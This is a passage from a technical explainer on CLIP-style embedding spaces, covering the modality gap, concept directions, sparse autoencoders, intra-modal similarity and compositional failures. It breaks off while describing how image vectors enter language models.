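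The digit experiment doesn't rule out differences in information, either. Each encoder received a view with its own rotation and noise, which couldn't be predicted from the other view, and many handwritten digits look alike. Some pairs would therefore have been hard to match no matter how long training lasted.

### What captions leave out

A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions. The caption for a picture of a large blue bowl on a table might describe the colour, the size or only the bowl, and the image encoder can't predict which. Schrodi and colleagues call this an information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the gap. Because the encoder can't predict the caption's embedding exactly, there is a limit to how similar a matching pair can become. Once matching pairs reach that limit, the model can lower the loss only by making wrong pairs less similar, and one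 way to do this is to move all images away from all texts.

They tested the idea with synthetic digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The images were the same in every condition, but some sets of captions mentioned more of these attributes than others. The more attributes the captions included, the smaller the final gap. With complete captions, training closed the gap even though the encoders had started far apart. This is evidence that the initial cones alone are not enough to explain the final gap.

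Researchers trained CLIP models on about 12 million captioned images from the web, using full captions, half of each caption or a quarter. The gap between image and text embeddings was smaller with fuller captions. This is the most direct evidence about the cause of the gap in natural data, because only the text changed between the models. But shortening captions also makes them harder to tell apart, so the experiment can't show whether the gap comes from the missing information itself or from the matching errors it causes.

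Chowers and colleagues dispute this explanation with a small example in which two images share one caption. They calculate that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide, so the imbalance alone creates no gap. But their example has only one possible caption, so it can't represent uncertainty about which details a caption will mention. It also concerns the lowest possible loss, and they prove that training often stops without reaching it.

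### How a gap can lower the loss

Moving images and texts apart seems pointless if it lowers all the cosines in a row by the same amount, because the softmax ignores a shared change. But on the unit sphere, a gap also reduces the differences between cosines. Give every image an extra coordinate h and every text an extra coordinate −h, and shrink their other coordinates so that all lengths remain 1. A cosine of s then becomes

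(1 − h²) × s − h²

The −h² at the end doesn't affect the softmax, but the factor 1 − h² shrinks every lead. For a gap of 0.82, h is 0.41 and the factor is about 0.83, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.010 to 0.012.

Smaller leads reduce the penalty when the model is wrong. Suppose a single competing caption beats the right one by 0.02. At a temperature of 0.01, the penalty is 2.13 without the gap and 1.84 with it. If the right caption instead leads by 0.05, the gap raises the penalty from 0.007 to 0.016. The reduction on one such mistake offsets the increase on about thirty such correct answers.

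Mager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the limit of very low temperature. The penalty for image i is then roughly

(highest cosine in the row − cosine of the right caption) / τ

If some mistakes are unavoidable, the model can reduce the penalty for them without improving its ranking by moving all the cosines closer to their average. Schrodi and colleagues describe this as raising the entropy of the model's guesses, which means making them less certain.

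This would explain why mismatched pairs, incomplete captions and low temperatures all seem to matter. Less certain predictions work better when the training data has mistakes or missing information, and a low temperature increases the penalty for overconfidence. When Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model trained on full captions using quarter-length ones, the gap grew considerably more if they froze the temperature than if the model could adjust it. Mager and colleagues also held the temperature fixed in the digit experiment, so their encoders could make less confident predictions only by changing the embeddings.

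The explanation fits CLIP's original training less well, because the temperature could change but fell to its minimum. This suggests that more confident guesses lowered the loss overall. Schrodi and colleagues point out that the temperature affects all examples equally, while the embeddings can adjust the uncertainty for each example separately. This could explain why CLIP has both a low temperature and a large gap, though nobody has shown that it does. It also doesn't explain the small gap in the experiment by Fahim and colleagues, where the loss reached zero and no mistakes remained.

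### Adding same-modality comparisons

Mager and colleagues propose a modified loss called xNCE ("mixed noise-contrastive estimation"), which adds the same-modality comparisons that CLIP's loss lacks. xNCE swaps the image and text embeddings of some pairs in the batch before filling in the table of cosines, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Suppose the program swaps the photograph and caption in the dog pair only, in the batch with a dog, a cat and a diagram. The dog caption now starts its row, where the right answer is the dog photograph and the wrong answers are the captions for the cat and the diagram. If all captions lie far from all images, the wrong answers will score higher than the right one, so separating the modalities increases the loss.

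With half the pairs exchanged, xNCE reduced the distance between the digit encoders from 0.75 to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01. But a linear classifier identified the digits less accurately from the xNCE embeddings, with 88.1% accuracy compared with 92.2% for the ordinary loss.

For images and text, they fine-tuned a released CLIP model on COCO with several versions of the loss. One was a regularised loss from Fahim and colleagues, which adds terms that reward close matches and evenly spread embeddings. The table gives the main results:

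| Training loss | Gap length | Correct caption ranked first, COCO | Object recognition from image embeddings | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 18.2 | 51.9% |
| Ordinary loss, temperature of 0.7 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 70.5 | 15.5% |
| Regularised loss | 0.12 | 76.3% | 60.0 | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs exchanged | 0.12 | 75.8% | 17.9 | 54.0% |
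| xNCE, 50% of pairs exchanged | 0.05 | 75.2% | 28.9 | 46.3% |

(The paper's text gives 0.15 for the regularised loss, but its table gives 0.12.) The object recognition score measures how well a linear classifier can tell which of 80 kinds of object appear in a picture. A perfect score is 100.

Exchanging 1% of pairs removed most of the gap, left retrieval unchanged and raised ImageNet accuracy by about two percentage points. Exchanging half of them narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy. Training at a high temperature nearly eliminated the gap and made objects much easier to recognise from the embeddings, but it ruined zero-shot classification.

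The regularised loss and the lightest version of xNCE produce gaps of about the same length, but their ImageNet accuracies differ by ten percentage points. The size of the gap is evidently a poor guide to how useful the embeddings are. Fahim and colleagues reported that their regularised loss improved zero-shot classification, but they also replaced CLIP's last layer with a smaller one, which may be why Mager and colleagues got a different result.

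Fine-tuning on COCO probably reduced the general ability of all these models, since CLIP models of this size normally score around 68% on ImageNet. It is still unknown whether xNCE would help a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs.

### Does closing the gap help?

Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that smaller gaps went with better performance after controlling for factors such as model size, embedding size and the amount of training data. These three factors all had stronger links with performance than the gap did. Without the controls, models with larger gaps did slightly better, if there was any relationship at all. The controlled result is weak evidence that the gap does harm, because the models also differed in many other ways.

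Changing the gap of one model avoids that problem. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings along the gap vector and measured the best accuracy on several tasks. The gains were mostly below one percentage point. On satellite images, a smaller gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. On small photographs in ten categories, a larger gap raised it from 90.1% to 90.8%. They also repeated OpenAI's test for offensive labels on portraits. Increasing the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for every racial group, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white people. Still larger gaps made non-human labels more common, and smaller gaps made crime-related labels more common.

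Accuracy may be the wrong measure of whether the gap matters. Chowers and colleagues study how often noise in the text embeddings changes which text is nearest to an image, and they prove that closing the gap makes such changes less likely. The proof assumes that the gap is orthogonal to the differences between the texts, and that the noise averages to zero, is equally strong in all directions, and is uncorrelated between them.

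In a small example of the proof, two captions have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and an image has the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 1). These vectors don't all have length 1, but that doesn't matter here. The captions differ only in the first two coordinates, and the third represents the gap. The squared distances from the image are 1.05 and 2.45, so the first caption is nearest. Moving both captions by (0, 0, 1) reduces each squared distance by exactly 1, to 0.05 and 1.45, so the ranking stays the same.

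If noise shifts the third coordinate of the first caption by −0.4 and that of the second by +0.4, the squared distances with the original gap become 2.01 and 1.81, and the image is matched to the wrong caption. With the gap closed, they become 0.21 and 1.61, and the image is still matched to the right one. The noise tilts the boundary between the two captions in both cases, but the tilt has less effect on an image close to the captions.

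In real models, the gap vector is only nearly orthogonal to the texts. Chowers and colleagues therefore remove the part of it that lies along the differences between the texts, then move the texts along what remains. Across several models, in both image classification and multiple-choice questions about pictures, closing the gap this way left accuracy unchanged and made the answers more stable under random noise. The answers were also more stable when the researchers quantised the embeddings, rounding their numbers to a small set of values to save storage.

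Rephrasing is a harder test, since replacing "a photo of a" with another template can lower some models' accuracy by more than six percentage points. Rephrasing also violates the proof's assumptions, because it moves many captions in similar ways. Closing the gap still improved accuracy on reworded answers to questions about pictures. These tests all involve noise or rewording, and resistance to deliberately altered images is a separate problem.

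### Why two corrections give opposite results

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, seem to contradict this. They tested a correction that moves images and texts toward each other along the whole gap vector and then restores their lengths to 1. With x for an image, t꜀ for the caption of class c, and α for the strength of the correction, the first step is

x → x − αg  and  t꜀ → t꜀ + αg

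On ten image classification datasets, a small correction often helped, but a stronger one eventually reduced accuracy. At α = 0.5, where the image and text averages meet before the embeddings' lengths are restored, accuracy fell by an average of 15.1 percentage points. A larger CLIP model lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

At the worst setting for each dataset, the correction turned 33,804 right answers into wrong ones. On average, two thirds of these new errors went to only five classes per dataset. Sato and colleagues call this prediction-level hubness, where a hub is a class that receives a disproportionate share of the model's answers.

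The reason is visible in the dot product after the shift:

(x − αg) · (t꜀ + αg) = x · t꜀ + α(x · g) − α(g · t꜀) − α²|g|²

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class. The third term, −α(g · t꜀), differs between classes, so it gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty whatever the image shows. In Sato and colleagues' experiments, this term only approximates the bias because the lengths are restored to 1. It still predicted which classes would become hubs, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of answers per class. Subtracting the bias from the scores spread the answers more evenly on every dataset and usually recovered some of the lost accuracy.

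The same effect appears in the small example if the shift is slanted. Instead of (0, 0, 1), move both captions by (0.4, −0.4, 1):

| Position of the captions | Squared distance to the first caption | Squared distance to the second caption | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 | 2.45 | first |
| Moved by (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 1.45 | first |
| Moved by (0.4, −0.4, 1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | second |

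The slanted shift brings both captions closer to the image, but it shortens the second's distance more, which changes which caption is closer. Its dot products with the two captions are 0.4 and −0.4. The shift by (0, 0, 1) has a dot product of 0 with both captions, so it favors neither.

This suggests that the two papers agree. Chowers and colleagues remove the slanted part of the gap vector before shifting anything, which makes the term −α(g · t꜀) equal for all classes. Sato and colleagues leave that part in. This explanation is an inference, since neither paper tests the other's correction, and they also differ in which embeddings they move and whether they restore the lengths. But Chowers and colleagues report that moving texts along the unmodified gap vector affects accuracy inconsistently, as one would expect if the slanted part causes the damage.

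The safe correction has a drawback too, because it may close little of the gap. A thousand class captions can vary in every direction of a 512-dimensional space, and then no part of the gap vector is orthogonal to all their differences. Chowers and colleagues acknowledge that the usable part can be much shorter than the full vector. They offer a version that ignores the directions in which the texts vary least, which closes more of the gap but may reduce accuracy. How many directions to ignore is a practical choice that depends on the list of classes.

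Sato and colleagues limit their conclusion to classification. In a search, the same kind of bias would favor certain stored items for every query, but they haven't measured how much this would harm the ranked results.

### Retraining instead of shifting

Another option is to change the encoders, which can move each embedding differently. Sato and colleagues tested two such methods. CLIPRefine continues the training of a finished CLIP model. AlignCLIP, by Eslami and de Melo, trains a model from scratch with an added loss term that keeps embeddings of the same modality apart. Both reduced the gap and maintained or improved accuracy.

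CLIPRefine is the fairer comparison with shifting, because Sato and colleagues applied both to the same CLIP model. It concentrated the answers on a few classes less than shifting did, and it spread the images and texts more evenly over the sphere. On most datasets, its less accurate versions still tended to give more concentrated answers. The reason is less certain than for the shift, because further training changes much more than the gap.

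The evidence for AlignCLIP is more limited. Its only public version uses a different image encoder from the other models in the study and provided just 20 measurements. Mager and colleagues describe it as improving retrieval and other tasks, but because it was trained differently, its results can't show how much of any improvement comes from the smaller gap.

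## What do distances and directions in the shared space tell us?

Some directions in the shared space correspond to differences in meaning, even though the individual numbers in an embedding have no assigned meaning. A simple way to find such a direction is to subtract one caption's embedding from another's. What the captions share largely cancels, and the result points from the subtracted caption's meaning toward the other's.

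### Concept directions

Here is the subtraction with invented embeddings for "a photo of a dog in snow" and "a photo of a dog", both of length 1:

(0.48, 0.64, 0.6) − (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (−0.32, 0.64, 0)

Call the result s, for snow. The dot product of s with a photograph's embedding is the photograph's cosine with the snowy caption minus its cosine with the plain one. Three invented photographs give these scores:

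| Photograph | Embedding | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "dog in snow" | Dot product with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.26 |
| Dog in snow | (0.48, 0.64, −0.6) | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Snowy mountain | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The mountain image has no dog in it, so it fits the snowy caption worse than the snowy dog does, but it scores highest along s. The last entry in each vector represents the modality gap. It is 0.6 in both texts and −0.6 in every image, which lowers every image-text cosine, but subtracting one text from the other cancels it. In a real model the gap may not cancel completely, but the remainder adds about the same amount to every image's score, so comparisons between images still work.

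The direction represents less dog as well as more snow. Its first entry is negative because embeddings have a fixed length, so adding snow to the caption shrinks the dog component. The mountain scores high partly because it has no dog. Averaging the same subtraction over captions about cats, cars and houses would reduce this side effect.

A concept direction tests for one thing that somebody chose in advance. To find out what an image embedding contains more generally, one could rank a whole vocabulary by similarity, but the top of the list would probably be "dog", "puppy" and "retriever", with "snow" far below. SpLiCE, a method that Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, instead looks for a short list of words whose vectors add up to the image's embedding:

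x ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

The w's are word embeddings, and the c's are weights that can't be negative and are mostly zero. Once "dog" is in the sum, "puppy" adds little, and the best next word is one that accounts for what "dog" leaves out, such as "snow". The method first subtracts the average image embedding from images and the average text embedding from words, since otherwise much of the sum would go toward offsetting the modality gap. It can only find concepts that are in its vocabulary.

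### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Earlier attempts to interpret CLIP looked at single neurons, the units in a network that each output one number. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found some neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept in several forms. The best-known one responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of Spider-Man, and an image of the written word "spider".

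This helps to explain why CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod, with a probability of 99.7%, when researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Web captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, so an encoder that recognizes those words will match more pairs during training. But the encoder then can't reliably separate an object from its written name. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau showed that the two are at least partly separable by finding a projection of the embeddings that removes much of the information about spelling.

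Most neurons are harder to interpret than the spider neuron. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes individual neurons as often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore now study directions that an algorithm finds instead of individual neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It resembles SpLiCE, except that it learns the list instead of taking it from a dictionary. In one common version, the calculation is

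z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … 

The first line scores every direction for the embedding x, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line adds up the k directions, weighted by their scores, to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W, b and the directions d to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each direction with its score is a feature. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers name them by looking at the images and captions that activate them most.

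Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. To check whether the features belong to the model or are accidents of the autoencoder's training, they trained five autoencoders for SigLIP 2, each with 4,096 features and a different random start. They then matched the features between every two runs as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was only 0.16.

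But the 512 most active features carried about 99% of the total activation, and their average cosine was 0.92. If the same pairs stay matched in the full set, the other 3,584 features average about 0.05, so a second run finds almost entirely different ones. Rare features can still be recognisable, such as one for yaks and one for Valentine's Day hearts. The common ones were broader, such as "red" or "two women", and persisted when the training mixture changed from five images per caption to five captions per image. A common feature is therefore probably a real property of the embedding space, while a rare one needs checking in a second run.

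Nearly all of the activation went to features that respond only to images or only to text, even though the purpose of the space is to compare the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction on its own to tell images from captions, and a substantial number did little better than chance, so those directions do not closely follow the gap between images and texts.

The researchers attribute this to the cut-off in the TopK step. Suppose a snow feature scores 0.30 on snowy photographs and 0.25 on captions about snow, and needs about 0.28 to be among the top k. The feature is active only for the photographs, although its direction is almost as close to the captions. A different feature may be active for the captions and point in nearly the same direction. To find such pairs, the researchers multiply two quantities: how strongly two features are active together on matching images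 and captions, and the cosine of the angle between their directions. For example, this method linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of caption features.

This suggests that the split is partly a product of the method, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) supports this interpretation. Standard autoencoders gave separate image and text features in the same four models. The paper's alternative, based on matching pursuit, picks one feature at a time and subtracts it before choosing the next. With this method, a picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may start with different features but later share one for "zebra". *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the separate autoencoder by making the embeddings sparse during CLIP's training, and reports features that work for both modalities with little loss of performance.

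### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, treat the split between image and text features as something useful to measure. Their Modality Dominance Score can be computed for each entry of an embedding, with or without an autoencoder:

R(d) = average over matching pairs of |x_d| / (|x_d| + |y_d|)

Here x_d is entry d of the image's embedding, and y_d is the same entry of the caption's. If x_d is 0.06 and y_d is 0.02, the pair contributes 0.75 to the entry's score. An entry is vision-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all entries, language-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise.

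To test the labels, Yan and colleagues set groups of entries to zero in a large CLIP model and trained simple classifiers on the remainder:

| Entries set to zero | Image classification | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 vision-dominant | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| 426 random | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 language-dominant | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random | 75.6% | 69.3% |

Deleting each group affects its own modality most, as expected, but the difference from deleting random entries is one percentage point or less. The group sizes are also odd, because they leave only 44 of the 1,024 entries as cross-modal, although the paper calls the cross-modal features the majority. For 96% of the entries to score more than one standard deviation from the mean, nearly all of them would have to sit in two tight clusters just beyond that distance, but the paper describes a spectrum of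 scores.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the labels reflect meaning. For each entry, they took the 20 images that activate it most and measured how similar those images are to one another. In ordinary CLIP, the images were no more similar for vision-dominant entries than for language-dominant ones, and the corresponding test on texts failed too. After a sparse autoencoder had rewritten the embeddings, both tests were positive, clearly so for text. The score seems more informative about an autoencoder's features than about CLIP's raw entries.

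In an image-generation test, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for an unspecified animal and mixed in parts of the embedding of a horse picture. Mixing in language-dominant entries produced the shape of a horse, while vision-dominant entries carried over colours and background texture, with some distortion. These are a few examples judged by eye, and the paper includes no human study of its labels.

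### Can CLIP compare two images?

People often use CLIP's image encoder alone, for instance to find similar photographs. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that this works badly because CLIP's loss never compares two images. If two photographs each have a cosine of 0.6 with the caption "a cat", their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.28 to 1, and no term in the loss specifies the value. They call this problem intra-modal misalignment.

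Their remedy, modality inversion, replaces an image's embedding with one from the text side. It puts an invented word into the sentence "a photo of …" and adjusts that word's vector until the text encoder's output is similar to the image's embedding. It then uses this output to search the stored images, so the search compares a text vector with images, as in training.

Across 15 datasets, inversion improved image-to-image search by two to three points on average. For the larger of OpenAI's two CLIP models in the study, mean average precision, which is 100 when every relevant image ranks ahead of every irrelevant one, rose from 52.0 to 55.3. The same inverted vectors lowered that model's zero-shot classification accuracy from 72.2% to 68.4%. Mistretta and colleagues take this as proof that inversion doesn't improve the vectors themselves. They think it helps only when it turns a comparison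 within one modality into one between images and text.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject both the argument and the reading of the results. The freedom in the cat example exists, they say, only because the example has one caption. Put the "cat" caption at (1, 0) in a plane. A photograph with a cosine of 0.6 could then be at (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). Add a second caption at (0, 1), and a cosine of 0.8 with it leaves only the first position. In a space with d dimensions, d captions are enough:

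X = T⁻¹S

The rows of T are the d caption embeddings, the columns of X are the image embeddings, and S holds the cosines between every caption and every image. Once the image embeddings are known, we can compute the cosine between any two images. For CLIP, this takes at most 1,024 captions, a tiny fraction of its training data.

The algebra is right, but it needs a stronger condition than Herzog and Wang state. They require only that the captions have distinct embeddings, but T has an inverse only if no caption's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. The result is also more reliable when the caption embeddings are far apart. Two captions with a cosine of 0.99 still fix a position in the plane, but an error in the measured cosines can become ten times larger in the calculated position. In practice, image details that captions hardly ever mention are therefore determined only imprecisely.

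The argument also takes the image-text cosines as given, although many different sets of cosines give almost the same contrastive loss. So the proof shows that image-image distances follow from the image-text distances a model has learned, but both could still be poor. Herzog and Wang concede that no such fixed captions exist during training, and offer a second derivation without them.

Their experiments are more persuasive. Mistretta and colleagues had used a simple collection of cat and dog photographs to show how badly CLIP compares images. Herzog and Wang repeated the test with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two image encoders trained without text:

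| Model | Search with a text | Search with an image | Classification, 1 example per class | Classification, 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 87.1 | 84.2 | 99.7 |
| DINOv2 | – | 81.8 | 76.2 | 97.3 |
| DINOv3 | – | 84.3 | 80.2 | 97.8 |

Herzog and Wang attribute CLIP's poor image search to the query, because a single image doesn't show which of its features matter. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is similar to photographs of other dogs and also to photographs of cats on sofas. Searching with the word "dog" or with 16 examples makes it clear that the animal matters. CLIP's loss never compares images with each other, but this is unlikely to be the cause, since encoders trained only on images do worse.

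On eleven harder datasets, the comparison is less one-sided. With 16 examples per class and a plain nearest-average classifier, SigLIP reached 82.5%, SigLIP 2 83.0%, DINOv2 78.2% and CLIP 73.5%. CLIP was behind DINOv2 at every number of examples. SigLIP 2 scored only 0.5 points higher than SigLIP, despite adding an image-image loss. These models were trained on different data, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the loss contributes.

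Herzog and Wang also explain why inversion helps. Squeezing a photograph into one invented word discards most of it except the main subject, which is usually what the dataset's labels describe. If so, a much cheaper way of discarding the rest should work too. They took the embeddings of "a photo of …" for the ImageNet class names, found the directions in which these vary most, and compared images along those directions only. Mean average precision over 13 datasets was:

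| Model | Original embeddings | Inversion | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger version | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

Projection, which doesn't convert any image to text, beat inversion in 51 of 52 comparisons. But it lowered CLIP's scores by 2.3 and 1.0 points when the task was to find driving scenes with the same weather or time of day, where the background matters. If projection worked by correcting misaligned distances, it should have helped there too.

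One result still supports Mistretta and colleagues' account. As it predicts, inversion gains almost nothing on SLIP, a model like CLIP with an added image-image loss. If inversion worked only by isolating the main subject, it should have helped SLIP too, since projection did. SLIP is much weaker than CLIP on most of these datasets, which may explain the difference. The dispute isn't over, since *IsoCLIP* (2026) still describes CLIP's image-image similarities as sub-optimal and proposes another correction that needs no training. On present evidence, though, ambiguity explains more of the results than misalignment does. CLIP's image distances are usable, and they improve when the user can specify which directions matter.

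### Object bias

An unadjusted cosine similarity combines every kind of resemblance, and some kinds affect it more than others. Schrodi and colleagues measure whether objects affect it more than attributes such as colour or material. They take the average similarity of image pairs that share an object and subtract the average for pairs that don't. They do the same for attributes, subtract the attribute result from the object result, and halve the difference. Suppose the average cosine is 0.70 for pairs that share an object and 0.50 for pairs that don't, and 0.58 for pairs that share a colour and 0.54 for pairs that don't. The object bias is then ½ × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08.

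Most of the 98 models tested had a positive score. Captions are more likely to mention a visible object than a visible attribute. Someone who photographs a brown dog on a wooden floor will nearly always write "dog", but will often leave out "brown" and "wooden". Overall word frequency doesn't explain the scores, because attribute words are more frequent than object words in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web.

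To test this, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on their synthetic digits. For each model, they chose a different property, such as colour or thickness, and mentioned it in every caption. Each model became biased toward its own property. The encoder evidently gives most weight to whatever a caption is most likely to contain. An image search with CLIP therefore favours the properties that people usually mention in captions.

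Object bias doesn't seem to be why these models recognise attributes poorly. Models with less object bias were not clearly better at attribute tasks, and models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at attributes too.

### What similarity misses

The additive structure that makes concept directions work also makes it hard to represent which attribute belongs to which object. If a caption's embedding were exactly the sum of its concepts, "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" would both be red + cube + blue + ball, and no image could be closer to one than to the other. An encoder could avoid this by adding a separate component for "red cube", but the number of such combinations grows very quickly. Training also does little to encourage such components, because a random batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different arrangement.

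CLIP often behaves as if its embeddings were exact sums, although real embeddings aren't. Winoground, a test Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, has 400 sets of two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A CLIP model chose the right caption for both images in about 31% of the sets. Guessing would give 25%, and people scored about 90%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported the same year that several models often failed to prefer the correct caption over one with its words rearranged or its relation reversed, such as "the grass is eating the horse". They also showed that a model can do well on standard image-text search while ignoring word order, so ordinary benchmarks had not exposed the problem.

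The weakness is real, but individual scores on tests of this kind are poor measures of its size. Hsieh and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model with no access to the images could beat vision-language models on several of these tests by rejecting the less plausible sentence. Winoground can instead understate a model's ability, because some of its pictures are hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to word order.

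Negation is more of a problem for search, because users ask for pictures without something. "A street with no cars" shares nearly all its words with "a street with cars", and web captions seldom mention what is absent. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle negation, using about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. Many models performed at about chance level. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 28 percentage points, so the training data is at least part of the cause.

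Cosine similarity reflects number poorly for a similar reason. Captions for two dogs and for three dogs differ in one word, and many captions just say "dogs". The space holds some information about number, as the feature for "two women" in SigLIP 2 suggests, but this information has little effect on the cosine. A high similarity is therefore good evidence that a picture and a sentence involve the same things, but much weaker evidence about how many there are, how they are arranged, or whether the sentence says one of them is missing.

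## How do image vectors enter a language model?

Researchers use the word "alignment" for two relationships between images and text. In a dual encoder such as CLIP, alignment means that an image's vector is more similar to its own caption's vector than to the vectors of other captions. In a VLM assistant, which answers in text, it means that the language model can use the vectors it receives from an image. Cosine similarity measures alignment in a dual encoder directly. Researchers usually judge alignment in an assistant indirectly, by checking whether it describes images and answers questions about them correctly.

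### From pixels to an answer

Suppose someone gives an assistant a photograph of a dog and asks, "What animal is this?" A program splits the question into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table. These vectors pass through the language model's layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, attention lets every token draw on earlier ones. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. To add the photograph, the program has to turn it into more vectors of the same length as the token vectors.

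In the set-up of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a program scales and crops the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 square patches, 16 along each side. Each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. An image encoder then computes one vector per patch. Its attention layers combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can also reflect the ear next to it.

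These vectors usually have the wrong length, and nothing in the language model's training prepared it for them. A small network called a projector converts each one into a visual token. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the conversion and the resulting sequence like this (here with 256 patches):

pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

x = [p₁, …, p₂₅₆, e₁, …, eₙ]

Here vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, pᵢ is the visual token, and the e's are the word vectors of the question. The language model processes the whole sequence x as it would a sequence of words and writes its answer one token at a time.

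In the simplest training recipe, the encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the projector's weights change. The language model predicts the caption of each training image, and the loss is high when the correct next token gets a low probability:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image)

The gradient passes back through the frozen language model to the projector. This loss depends only on how well the visual tokens lead the model to the right words. It doesn't compare image vectors with text vectors, as the contrastive loss does, or reward visual tokens for being close to word vectors.

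The projector can be remarkably small. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only a projector of 50 million parameters, less than a hundredth of a percent of the language model's size. The training data were 131,072 conversations about images, followed by maths problems presented as pictures. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of the result, with and without access to the images:

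| Test | Guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with figures) | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK (visual skills such as judging depth), one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

The projector gave the language model useful information about single images. It helped little with comparisons between images, which were absent from the training data. The model also scored 42.3% on MMMU-Pro without any pictures, which shows how much of a score on a "visual" test can come from text alone.

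A projector is specific to its language model. Lee and colleagues looked for a linear map with an offset to convert the word vectors of one model, Kimi, into those of several Qwen3 models. They used 95,369 tokens that the two model families share, but the converted vectors had cosines of only 0.36 to 0.50 with the actual Qwen3 vectors. The map provided a rough starting point for a new projector, which still needed training.

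### Projectors, queries and cross-attention

*MS-Resampler* (2026) describes a pipeline shared by the best-known early assistants, Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. An encoder produces visual vectors, and a connecting module makes them compatible with the language model. The systems differ mainly in that module.

LLaVA, which Haotian Liu and co-authors introduced in 2023, uses the simplest method. It applies the same small projector to each patch vector separately, so every patch becomes a visual token. The projector was a single linear layer in the first version and a two-layer network in the next. The drawback is that the language model has to process many tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 per image, far more than a typical question contains.

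BLIP-2, also from 2023, greatly reduces this computation with a query module. The module has 32 learned vectors, called queries, each of which gathers information from all the patches through attention. The language model then receives 32 visual tokens for every image. Small details are easily lost when so few vectors have to represent the whole picture.

DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) inserts new cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model, instead of putting visual tokens among the word vectors. In these new layers, the text tokens draw information from the image vectors. A learned gate controls how much each new layer contributes. The gates start at zero, so when training begins the system behaves exactly like the original language model.

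A developer can also train one model on text and images together from the start, instead of adding images to a finished language model. Meta's Chameleon (2024) did this by converting each image into discrete tokens from a fixed list, the same form as its text. The model in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) instead uses continuous image vectors from a frozen encoder. Its text and visual tokens share the attention step in each layer but have separate weights in the step after it, and this separation improved both text prediction and answers about images. Among the encoders tested, SigLIP 2's gave the best results on image generation and on questions about images.

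### What recent open models use

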